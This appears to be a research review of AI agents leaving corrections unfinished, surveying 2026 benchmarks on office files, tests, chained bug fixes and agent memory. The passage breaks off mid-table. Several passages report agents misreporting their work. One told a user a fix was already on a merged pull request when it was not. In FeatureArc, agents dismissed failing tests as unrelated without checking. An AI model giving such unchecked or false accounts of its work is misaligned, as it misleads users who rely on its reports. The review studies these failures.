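# Incomplete self-correction by AI agents: errors fixed in one place and left in derived files

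## What an incomplete correction is

An incomplete correction fixes an error in at least one place and leaves it in another that needed the same fix. AI agents are exposed to this problem because one agent can write the same fact into a report, its summary, a data file, a chart and a note for later use during one job. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. The agents discussed here run on large language models and use tools to read and write files, run programs and send messages.

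In one task from OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tests of how agents edit office files, a business analyst asks an agent to correct California's electricity total for January 2024 (task OBM-032; Wu and Wu, 2026, *The Last Mile Is the File*). The review workbook gives 20,705,477 megawatt-hours (MWh), but the authoritative records imply 20,075,477. The workbook has a 7 and a 0 swapped, which makes its total 630,000 MWh, or about 3%, too high. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in the meeting slides, and the written conclusions that rest on the total, without changing the raw records, the other states or the other months.

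If the agent corrects only the workbook, people who see the chart at the meeting will believe the total was 20.7 million MWh, and anyone who reads only the conclusions will believe whatever the high figure seemed to support. If the agent corrects the slides but not the workbook, the next analyst to open the workbook may copy the wrong total into a new report. The chart itself can also be only partly corrected, because PowerPoint stores a chart's numbers both in the cache behind the picture and in a small embedded workbook. If the agent changes only the cache, the chart looks right until a colleague opens the embedded workbook. A related task in the benchmark plots the same January total next to 17.74 million MWh for February. An uncorrected January value would make that chart show a fall of 14% instead of the true 12%.

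Wu and Wu present the half-finished versions of OBM-032 as illustrations. All three products they tested completed the task. None had to find the error, because the request included an approved correction.

### Terms

The *source* of a fact is the authoritative record that other places take it from. In OBM-032, the raw records are the source. Some projects build this idea into their file layout. In *Glite ARF* (2026), a framework for research by coding agents, each piece of data has "a single home", the folder of the task that produced it.

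A *derived artifact* is a file, passage, data field, chart, test, memory note or message whose content an agent or a person copied, computed or restated from a source. A *dependent* (some papers say "descendant") is an item whose content is based on a given fact. The whole slide deck is a derived artifact, but only the January value in its chart and perhaps a sentence or two are dependents of the January total.

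A dependent is *stale* when it still states or uses something that was true or believed before the correction and is wrong now. Not every dependent of a corrected fact goes stale. For example, a sentence saying that California passed 20 million MWh in January depends on the total but is still true after the correction, while a sentence saying that it passed 20.5 million is now false. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this difference.

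*Propagation* means carrying a correction from the place first fixed to every dependent that needs it. An agent is *under-editing* if it leaves a required change undone, and *over-editing* if it changes something that should have stayed as it was. If the agent in OBM-032 updates the workbook and the slides but also rewrites the raw records, it has over-edited and damaged the evidence needed to check the new figure. Agreement between all the places is not enough, since a workbook, a chart and a conclusion can all give the same wrong figure, 20,705,477.

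To propagate a correction, an agent has to know which items depend on the one it corrected. *Provenance* is the record of what went into an item. A *dependency graph* records items as nodes and the dependencies between them as edges. *Re-derivation* means regenerating a dependent item from the corrected source instead of patching its text.

### Loud and silent leftovers

A leftover error is loud if it triggers an error message or a failed check, and silent if everything keeps running. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether something is missing or stale. A deleted file, a broken import or a renamed function can stop a program from building, but a changed value passes into all the code that reads it and the build still succeeds. Whether a leftover error is loud or silent therefore depends largely on how the derived artifact gets its content.

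Exact copies repeat a name, path or number character for character. If a programmer renames a function and one file still imports it under the old name, the program stops with an error at the import. An uncorrected copy of a wrong number causes no such error, because the program still accepts it as a valid number.

A leftover error that should be obvious can become easy to miss because of how an agent's tools work together. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in pyflow, a program-analysis tool whose code repository includes an instruction file for coding agents. The file lists `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. Those tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but the old path stayed in the instruction file through two later edits. The command should fail visibly because the folder no longer exists. However, agents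 piped the output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, and a shell normally reports the exit status of the last command in a pipe. Since `tail` had worked, the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with the old instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own bug fix ran no tests. The printed output showed that no tests had run, and the agents generally recovered within a few steps, but none of them repaired the instruction file.

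Computed values include totals, averages, charts and statistical results. A live spreadsheet formula updates when its inputs change, but a stored result does not, and nothing signals that it is out of date. In another OfficeEditBench task, OBM-034, the product WorkBuddy delivered a workbook whose values were correct at delivery but did not update when the source data changed. The operator of the test reported that the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The next correction to the source data would therefore leave the workbook out of date.

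An outdated restatement in prose almost never triggers an error, because few projects have a program that checks sentences. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026), which is about an archive rather than agents, gives a small example from its own drafting. The abstract gave 36% for a figure that Section 6 gave as 37%. The lower figure was correct until the collection grew. The paper calls a stale number in one place worse than a missing one, because a reader who checks cannot tell which of the two figures to believe.

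A restatement may not contain the value that changed. In OBM-058, the request redefined a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy's edited document stated the new rule but still labelled a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time, once in a paragraph and once in a table. A search for the old threshold would miss the label "on time" because it contains no number.

Structured data and metadata are entries that programs read, such as database fields, configuration keys, tags and the data embedded in a chart. Removing a database column is likely to break whatever still reads it, which makes the leftover reference easy to notice. A field with an outdated value is harder to notice because it still has the right type and format, so programs accept it. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey of agents that work with linked financial records, describes a loan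 review in which agents received an amendment and sometimes missed required updates to records or instructions.

Records about the work include commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to saved changes), status reports, task trackers and notes of what someone has already verified. Errors in these records mostly cause no visible failure, and they do particular harm because people use the records to decide whether to look any further. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent pushed a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR" (a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a batch of changes into shared code). The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the fix was on the agent's branch but not in the merged code.

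A verification note can become false even if no one edits it. Hsu and colleagues describe a session that checks a piece of converted code against a reference and records that the two match. A later revision of the reference changes one entry in a lookup table. The project still compiles, but the note is now false. Occasionally a stale record is visibly wrong, as when a hand-kept tracker in the Glite ARF project listed 75 of 64 tasks as completed.

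Agents carry summaries, cached results and learned procedures from one session to the next as stored memories, and each can outlast its source. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) give examples in *MEMOREPAIR*: a deleted preference survives in a summary, a corrected tool response stays in a cache, and an obsolete interface persists in a stored procedure. The procedure may well fail with a visible error the next time the agent runs it, but the summary produces no error, and the agent goes on reasoning from it. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, answer accuracy was 0.907 with the stale conclusion left in memory and 0.996 without it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, attributes the problem to systems treating an update as a local edit and rarely re-examining the summaries, skills and commitments that came from the old value.

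### Who finds the error

An agent may find an error in its own earlier work, a person may point one out, or the source may change, so that a statement that was right last week is now wrong even though nobody made a mistake. Propagating the correction looks similar in all three cases, but results from one case may not carry over to another. *Self-correction* means an agent's correction of its own earlier output, whether the agent found the error or somebody told it, and researchers who use the term should state which of the two they tested.

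*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how language models respond to errors in their own output and to errors that come from outside. Most of the models tended to miss their own. They used words that typically open a correction, such as "But" and "However", 179.5% more often after external errors than after their own on one set of mathematics problems, and 73.6% more often on another. The size of the gap may have changed since those 2025 models. Still, a good score on errors supplied to an agent is weak evidence of how well it handles errors it has to notice by itself.

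In OBM-032 the analyst supplies the correction, and the error doesn't have to be the agent's own. In pyflow the source changed because the tests moved, and the loan amendment is also a change of source. Engineers who run computer systems call the slow version of this "configuration drift", the growing difference between a system's declared state and its actual one.

Cases in which agents find errors left behind by their own corrections are harder to find. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, in which a team of agents wrote a paper about quantum computing experiments. After a reviewer agent complained about inconsistent numbers, a writer agent made repairs. A coder agent then found that the Discussion gave one result as 23 standard errors while the Conclusion still gave 26. The coder checked the data file, where the mean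 was 0.1208 and the standard error 0.005244, a ratio of 23.0, and corrected the Conclusion. The system corrected its own output, but the coder had not made the earlier repairs, so the case falls somewhere between an agent finding its own error and being told about it by another agent. The manuscript also correctly gave 26 standard errors for a different experimental setting, so replacing every 26 with 23 would have fixed the Conclusion but made that figure wrong.

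Introducing a new error while editing is a separate failure. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 language models long series of edits on real documents. The models made sparse but severe errors and did not report them. Even the strongest models tested, from early 2026, had corrupted an average of 25% of document content after 20 interactions. The documents were sound at the start, so the models had no earlier errors to correct.

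From the outside the two failures can look the same, because both end with two places that disagree. Late in the run that Liu and colleagues recorded, the coder agent added a panel to a figure. Its code assumed 20 measurements for every circuit, although one setting had 100. The panel consequently showed a confidence interval of 0.101 to 0.143 for that setting, while a table in the appendix had the correct 0.112 to 0.130. An experimenter agent found and fixed the fault. (Its summary put the excess width at about 30%, although its own before-and-after figures make the faulty interval more than twice as wide, so the record of the repair contained an error too.)

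*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis jobs, counts a wrong answer as an inherited error rather than a new one only if the current step has no obvious mistake of its own, uses a wrong upstream result, and would probably come out right, or nearly right, if that result were corrected. By this rule, the new panel's error is not inherited, because the panel's input data were already correct and the wrong number of measurements was in its own code.

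## How often AI agents leave corrections unfinished

Five benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents leave a required change undone. Their results differ widely, mostly because they leave different amounts of the work to the agent. Some tests specify the correction, and the agent only has to carry it through. In others, the agent learns that something has changed and has to work out what else the change affects. Three of the benchmarks also have the agent build on its own earlier fixes without telling it whether those fixes were complete.

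### Corrections that a person specifies

OfficeEditBench, which includes the California electricity task, mostly tests corrections of the first kind. Wu and Wu gave its 170 tasks to three commercial products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, and froze the results on September 26, 2026. The archive labels the model behind Codex as gpt-6-sol. For each task, a program checks whether the delivered files contain every required change and whether the content outside the request is unchanged. A task passes only if every check passes.

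| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 tasks) | 43 passed (86%) | 29 passed (58%) | 42 passed (84%) |
| Medium (70 tasks) | 37 passed (53%) | 35 passed (50%) | 44 passed (63%) |
| Hard (50 tasks) | 0 passed | 0 passed | 0 passed |
| Hard: complete sets of valid files delivered | 46 | 50 | 49 |

Easy tasks change something small in one file, such as a date, a formula or a table heading. Medium tasks are business edits, many of which affect linked charts or text. Each hard task comes with a workbook of at least 160,000 rows, a deck of more than 100 slides, a Word document of about 90 pages and two or three evidence files. Some hard requests approve only part of a proposed change, or amend it late.

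A task also fails if the agent damages something it should have left alone, so these pass rates don't measure how often agents finish corrections. On the easy tier, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly but failed eight tasks, each because a hidden worksheet in the workbook had become visible. Nineteen of Doubao's 21 easy failures were slide decks that scored 10 points out of 100, apparently because the grader could not match the objects in the edited deck to those in the original. When that happens, the grader marks every content check as failed, so the score doesn't show whether the requested text was right.

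The medium tier is more informative. WorkBuddy failed at least one check on the required changes in 25 of the 70 tasks (36%), and Codex did so in 21 (30%). WorkBuddy failed a check on protected content in 22 tasks and Codex in 9. Doubao's archived scores do not separate the two kinds of check. The 36% and 30% are OfficeEditBench's closest measure of how often agents leave corrections incomplete, and they are probably a little too high. In the task that plots California's January total next to February's, the grader rejected Codex's exact figure, 20.075477 million MWh, because the reference answer used the rounded figure 20.0755.

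On the hard tier, no delivered set of files passed every check on required changes. All-or-nothing scoring makes a zero pass rate more likely when a task has dozens of checks. An agent that got each of 40 independent checks right 95% of the time would pass only about 13% of its tasks. But most of these results fell well short of passing. With the checks on required changes weighted by importance, WorkBuddy's files averaged 41%, Doubao's 35% and Codex's 45%. WorkBuddy came close on one task, OBW4-050, scoring 90 out of 100. It put the approved figure for France, 43,600, into the workbook and its charts, but failed a check on the review note and some checks on content outside the request.

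In two of the medium tasks, WorkBuddy got the requested value right but left the correction unfinished. In one of them, OBM-034, the delivered workbook no longer updated. It passed the checks on recalculated numbers and chart data, but failed the two checks on whether the formula was still editable and still responded to its source data, and scored 77. The score logs confirm both failures but not the operator's explanation that a constant had replaced the formula. Codex passed the same task.

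All three products failed OBM-058, the task with the new definition of a late flight. WorkBuddy's document stated the new rule but twice labelled a late flight as on time, and it scored 62.5. To get those labels right, the agent had to reread the document and check each flight's label against the new definition.

WorkBuddy changed too much in OBM-062. It changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but in rewriting the sentence it dropped the condition that the supplier must first submit a compliant invoice. A reader who checked only the new deadline would have missed the error.

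Wu and Wu do not treat the results as a controlled comparison of the products. WorkBuddy's results on the easy tasks include second and third attempts, and Doubao's results on the hard tasks come from a final snapshot after reruns and corrections. Nobody recorded whether the products had equal time or budgets. No human reviewers have judged the files blind, so it is unclear how many rejected files a real client would have accepted. The 50 hard tasks are variations on four shared workspaces, and Wu and Wu wrote the requests themselves instead of collecting them from office workers.

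The tasks also differ somewhat from self-correction because the request or the evidence supplied with it determines what is correct, as in the California example.

### Changes whose effects the agent has to find

A software test is a derived artifact because it restates in code what a program is supposed to do. When the program's behaviour changes, some of its tests must change too. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents find those tests. Their benchmark, TEBench, appeared in May 2026 and contains 314 real code changes from 10 open-source Java projects.

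Shang and colleagues began with 67,670 commits (saved sets of changes). They kept those in which the developers had changed code and tests together and the new tests measurably changed the test results or how much of the code the tests ran. For each one, they rebuilt the project with the new code and the old tests. They told the agent that the code had changed and that the tests might be out of date, and let it search the project and run anything. Then they compared the tests the agent had changed or added with those the developers had.

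They tried seven combinations of agent software and model. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex CLI ran with GPT-5.3 Codex, and the open-source agent OpenCode ran with Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models. They scored each combination on precision (the share of the tests the agent touched that the developers had also touched), recall (the share of the developers' tests that the agent touched) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

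F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Codex CLI had the highest F1, at 49.4% (43.4% precision and 57.4% recall). The lowest F1 was 45.7%, so changing the model or the agent software made little difference.

Recall is the more useful number here, because whatever the agent failed to touch is what it left behind. Overall recall ran from 53% to 59%, which means that the agents missed between 41% and 47% of the tests that the developers had updated or added. The misses depended heavily on the kind of test:

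| What the developers did | Average share the agents missed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired a test that failed after the change | 32% | 59.9% |
| Added a test for new behaviour | 55% | 52.9% |
| Revised a test that still passed | 58% | 35.8% |

Shang and colleagues call the tests in the last row "stale", using the word more loosely than this report does. Some of these tests assert something that is no longer true, but others are just too weak to detect the new behaviour.

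Their main example, from the HTML-reading library jsoup, is of the weaker kind. A developer changed 12 lines in a method that decides whether certain elements go on a new line in formatted output. Three existing tests failed because they expected the old layout. A fourth, `unwrap`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly and added a new test. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6 all repaired the three failing tests, but none changed `unwrap`. The four other combinations behaved similarly. Codex CLI first ran the tests in one file, where a single test failed, and found the other two failures only when it later ran the whole suite.

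The agents missed needed edits and made unneeded ones in the same tasks. When the developers had changed only one test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average, and precision fell to 13.6%. Telling an agent to change more would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

The agents had more trouble finding the tests that needed updating than updating them. In tasks where the only tests that needed work still passed, the agents' F1 score for finding them was 33.1%. Their edits scored 78.4% on a measure that combines whether the tests run, how much of the relevant code they cover, and how closely they resemble the developers' versions.

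A simple program that searched for every test mentioning a changed class and method found 66% of the affected tests, a higher recall than any agent's. The tests it missed presumably depended on the changed code less directly, for example through a chain of other methods. It also flagged more than 39,000 tests that needed no change, so its precision was 2%.

The developers' edits are an imperfect guide to which tests needed changing. A developer may tighten a test while working nearby, and an agent that leaves that test alone has arguably left no error. So 58% is probably too high as a rate of stale tests left behind. However, recall counts an edit to the right test as a success even if the agent makes the wrong change.

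TEBench resembles self-correction more than OfficeEditBench does in one respect, because the agent has to find the dependents itself. But developers made the original change, often to add a feature or improve something, so there may have been no error to correct. The agent was also told to look for outdated tests, whereas an agent that has just fixed its own bug usually has no such instruction.

### Incomplete fixes that the agent later builds on

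If an agent's fix is incomplete and nobody notices, the agent's next task starts from faulty code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, July 2026) measures the harm that such fixes do later. The benchmark arranges 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The fixes in a chain change some of the same files, functions or classes.

Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked through the chains. Each model attempted every bug in two main settings, one starting from the developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs and the other from whatever the model's own earlier fixes had left. Averaged over all models and ways of managing the conversation, agents resolved 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own. Success on the first bug in a chain was about the same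 in both settings, as expected, because there were no earlier fixes at that point.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 cases in which an agent failed to resolve a later bug when building on its own earlier work, using the runs that kept the full conversation history for each bug. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same model had resolved the same bug when it started from the developers' fixes, so they attribute the failure to the model's own earlier patches. Where they could trace a failure to a single shared file, changes the agent had left out outnumbered unwanted changes by about nine to one.

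In a chain from MONAI, a Python library for medical imaging, for example, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. For a later bug, the agent edited the right file correctly, but a test still failed because it depended on the three changes missing from the earlier fix. In an example of the rarer kind, from Amaranth, a project for designing hardware, the agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing one bug, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

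The 48% may be somewhat too high. An agent's results vary from run to run, so if it can solve a bug about half the time, it may succeed in one setting and fail in the other by chance. The count does not subtract the opposite cases, in which the agent solved a bug only when it started from its own code. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the later tests require behaviour that no earlier bug report mentioned, so the agent could not have known to provide it.

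The nine-to-one ratio compares changes left out with changes that should not have been made. It has no separate category for a change made in the right place but done wrong. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes that category, which was the largest. In this benchmark, first released in March 2026 as EvoClaw, agents develop seven open-source projects through 98 "milestones", each a group of related changes with its own written requirements. New milestones unlock as the agent finishes the ones they depend on, and the agent keeps working in the same code throughout.

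Deng and colleagues traced the causes of errors in their strongest configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.6. They followed every test that had once passed and then failed through all later milestones until it passed again or the run ended. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the agent's code with the developers' and assigned a cause. Faulty logic accounted for about 57% of the recorded events. The rest were caused by omissions of a required part or by unnecessary changes, so omissions caused at most about 43%. These percentages count events in the history of failing tests, and one early mistake can produce many such events. The share of mistakes that were omissions could therefore be higher or lower.

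Early errors did a lot of damage to later work. The milestone score is the F1 of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent made pass, and precision is roughly the share of the resulting changes in test status that were improvements rather than breakages. When agents did each milestone separately, starting from correct code, leading models scored above 80%. When they worked through the milestones in sequence, the best score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no configuration fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

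The agents kept completing new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off as breakages accumulated. By the later milestones, most of the failures that Deng and colleagues recorded were either carried over from earlier milestones or tests that could no longer run. Most of the milestones the agents completed were early ones that depended on little else.

The benchmark could not detect some omissions. In one milestone for Nushell, a command-line shell, the developers changed seven files to improve how the program checks types, and removed duplicate code and old workarounds. The agent changed two files, leaving 35 lines of duplicate logic elsewhere and comments describing obsolete workarounds. Its version still passed all the tests for the new behaviour, so the test results would overstate how complete the change was.

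Neither benchmark clearly shows whether later tasks suffer because agents write code that is hard to build on or because the code is already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, was released in October 2026 and has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. As in ChainSWE, an agent does each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Pan and colleagues made sure that the developers' changes pass all the earlier tests at every step, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately replaced, so any earlier test that fails in the agent's version fails because of the agent's changes.

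Across 1,996 such pairs, from five coding systems with two models each, the share of tasks agents resolved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers'. When the earlier tests had to pass as well, the gap was 14.0 points. Almost all of that gap came from code that was already broken. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed at least one earlier test. Where the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already solved, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (+2.7 points, 95% confidence interval -0.5 to +6.1).

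The 22-point drop in ChainSWE is more fairly compared with the 14.0 than with the 5.6 points, because ChainSWE counts a bug as resolved only if tests that should already have been passing still pass. The bugs in each ChainSWE chain also all have overlapping fixes, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain have no functional connection to the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small, with a median of about 1,700 lines of Python.

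SWE-Maintain also shows that agents rarely fix their earlier failures while working on later tasks. Of the tasks that began with an earlier test already failing, only 1.9% ended with all the tests so far passing. In a library that reads code diffs, for example, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a faulty routine for splitting the input into lines. It reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed again, although it solved that second task when it started from the developers' code.

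The 1.9% figure comes from a strict measure. An agent counted only if it solved the new task and also repaired the old failure, which nobody had mentioned and whose tests it could not see. The old failure might also have been a first fix that was wrong from the start, so there was no correct change to carry over elsewhere.

### How close these rates come to self-correction

None of these rates measures self-correction directly. In OfficeEditBench and TEBench, the agent carries through a change that other people decided on. In the three benchmarks that let an agent's work accumulate, the unfinished code is the agent's own, but the tasks come from outside, and the scores mainly reflect how well the agent does the next task. A direct measurement would start with an error the agent had made and, after the agent had noticed or learned of it and made a first fix, count the other places that were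 still wrong. The paper-writing agents that Liu and colleagues recorded went through nearly all of those steps when they changed 26 standard errors to 23, though different agents took different steps, and a rate can't be calculated from a single case.

The 1.9% from SWE-Maintain is the closest figure, because the agent there encounters its own error without any warning. But it combines several things that a study of self-correction should measure separately, including whether the agent noticed the error and whether it could solve the new task. ChainSWE's nine-to-one ratio is more specific about what goes wrong, since it concerns required changes that an agent left out of its own fixes. But it covers only failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one shared file, and it excludes incomplete fixes that never caused a later failure.

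Agents might do worse at correcting their own errors than these figures suggest if they have to notice the error first, or better because they can remember where they wrote the faulty fact or what they changed last time. Jin and colleagues tested a similar advantage by letting agents keep the full record of their work on earlier bugs in the same chain. The record made almost no difference on average, raising the share of bugs resolved from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%.

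## Why an agent stops after the first fix

Researchers and practitioners have proposed five explanations. An agent may stop because nothing fails after the first fix, because its request or context covers only some of the affected places, or because it kept no record of what it had derived from the wrong fact. The language model may retain the new fact without revising the conclusions it drew from the old one, or it may add the new fact and leave the old one in place. Several of these explanations can apply to the same agent. Most of the evidence comes from agents that received a task or a correction from someone else.

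### Nothing fails any more

Coding agents typically work in a loop. They change the code, run it, read any error, fix the cause and run the code again. They stop when the run succeeds, even if the mistake remains in other files where it raises no error.

Shang and colleagues saw this pattern in TEBench, where agents missed more of the outdated tests that still passed than of those that failed. The prompt may have contributed, because it allowed agents to stop once the relevant tests passed and covered the changed code adequately. An agent could probably have met both conditions without touching jsoup's `unwrap` test.

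An agent can also stop because the tests pass, even though the code is still wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages. The engine passed every test the agent could see but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only 2 of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. Tests that the agent writes itself may not help, because it can repeat the same misreading in both the code and the tests. In most of the failures analysed in *TDD-Agent* (2026), the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's.

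Missing signals are only part of the explanation, because agents often don't act on the signals they do get. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the wrong belief or data. When they made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. A language model labelled the runs. They came from collections published in 2025, so current agents may do better.

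But newer agents also dismiss failing tests. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed 73 software features in stages. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran failed. In 321 of those, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its changes, but it had checked this by running the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of the 321.

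Continuing to work after a passing test also helps little. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports one set of runs in which 25% to 34% of those that passed a test chosen by the agent had a faulty patch at that point, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. The fix-and-test loop can explain why agents miss leftover errors more often when those errors cause no visible failure, but not why they leave errors in plain view uncorrected.

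### The request or the context covers only one place

A bug report usually describes one symptom and may name a file. The agent searches for that file, reads the code around it and fixes what it finds there. It may never open a file in another folder that depends on that code. The agent in ChainSWE's MONAI example stopped at the files named in the bug report.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 120 features and bug fixes that each needed changes in two or three code repositories. The best of seven combinations of agent software and model, Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol, completed 42.5% of them. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests for the requested behaviour while another did not. One request covered the Go, Python and Ruby libraries of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, but the agent changed only the Go library.

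The researchers then gave the same agent 89 of the tasks again with the same prompts, but one repository at a time. The agent now succeeded on 60% of the failed repositories it had left untouched when working on them together, but on only 9% of those it had edited. In the Sentry task, it completed all three libraries when it worked on them separately. The agent could therefore often make the missing change once it was working in the right repository.

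An agent started separately in a repository also learns that something there needs to change, which an agent correcting its own error would have to discover for itself. Splitting the work took about three times as many requests to the model. It raised success on bug fixes from 34% to 45% but lowered it on features from 43% to 32%. Some of the separate runs went wrong because the agent could no longer consult related code in the other repository.

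Agents sometimes identify all the changes a task needs and still stop before making them all. In a bug fix for MUI, a library of interface components, the agent identified two repositories that needed changes but finished after repairing only one. Across the seven combinations, agents identified a necessary change but never delivered it in 1% to 52% of failed runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share, often continuing to investigate and plan without starting the requested change.

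An agent may also look well beyond one file and still miss a copy, so narrow scope can't fully explain every incomplete fix. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) describes a patch that changed a project's required Python version in four places, including its Dockerfile and its automated test workflow, but left the old version in `.python-version`.

### The agent kept no record of what came from what

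Suppose an agent calculates a total, plots it and then writes a sentence about the plot. The files hold the three results but usually not the steps that connect them. If the total later turns out to be wrong, the agent has to remember or reconstruct those steps, perhaps in a new session that contains none of the earlier work.

*DeepRewind* (2026) points out that self-correction methods in which an agent reflects on its output or critiques it don't track which claims and drafts depend on an earlier decision. *MemShift* (2026) found a similar gap in three formats for moving memories between systems. All three store some provenance, but none records which version of a definition a stored conclusion depended on.

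In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding the missing record. In their simulated chats, an assistant verifies items such as software libraries and remembers the results. One library uses a model signed with a security key, and the library, model and key all pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant's memory still contains the note that the library passed. That note was true when the assistant wrote it, and the user's message about the key did not mention the library.

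With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. That fell to 0.3% when the memory also recorded the exact versions each result depended on. A program, rather than the agent, followed these links and marked a result as unsettled when anything it depended on had failed or had a newer version. Showing the links to the agent instead was less safe.

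The experiment also helps to separate the effect of missing records from that of limited context. With its whole memory in view but no links, the agent still published 25% of the affected items. Seeing everything helped a lot but did not replace the record. The record also depended on the information that went into it. When users stated the dependencies in different sessions from the results, the share published with the record rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%. In these simulations the facts changed and nobody had made an error, so the results apply to self-correction only by analogy.

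Other studies found that propagating corrections had little benefit or even did harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supplied their memory system with correct dependency links and asked 300 questions. Turning off propagation along the links raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested a procedure that linked each conclusion to the claims it depended on and revised the conclusion when a claim changed. Answer scores fell in five of six comparisons. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped from 72.6 to 68.5. The model could still draw on the original text for its final answers, so it may not have needed the revised conclusions, and each revision was another chance to make a mistake.

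### The model recalls the change but not its consequences

A language model can repeat a corrected fact and still rely on a conclusion it drew from the old one. Both statements are in its context, and often they don't contradict each other. To see that the conclusion no longer holds, the model has to work out what supported it and reason again from what remains. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) compares this to tests from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers edited facts stored in models. In those tests, the models were better at recalling a changed fact than at reasoning about its implications.

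*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests this kind of revision with short logic problems. The model reads some premises and judges a statement true, false or uncertain, then judges it again after one small edit to the premises. The edit adds or removes a supporting fact, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, or adds something irrelevant. The "inertia" rate is how often the model keeps its first answer when that answer was right before the edit but should change after it.

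| Model | Problems | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time Dhanda added a supporting fact, and wrong every time he removed one or added a defeating fact. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit, so its 40% is not evidence of skill at revision. The samples are tiny, since by Dhanda's definition the two 60% rates are based on at most 20 and 13 problems. The largest models have only about 4 billion parameters, and they had to pick a label without reasoning first.

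In November 2026, Park, Lim and Choi reported a larger study, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, that found nearly the opposite problem. They tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest of four tasks, the model picks the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. After the model chooses candidate B for its priority, the researchers withdraw that priority. B is still the right answer if it also has the highest score, but otherwise the answer should change. The other three tasks apply the same idea to tracking events (bAbI) and to logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter).

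| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct / with brief reasoning | Answer should change: direct / with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
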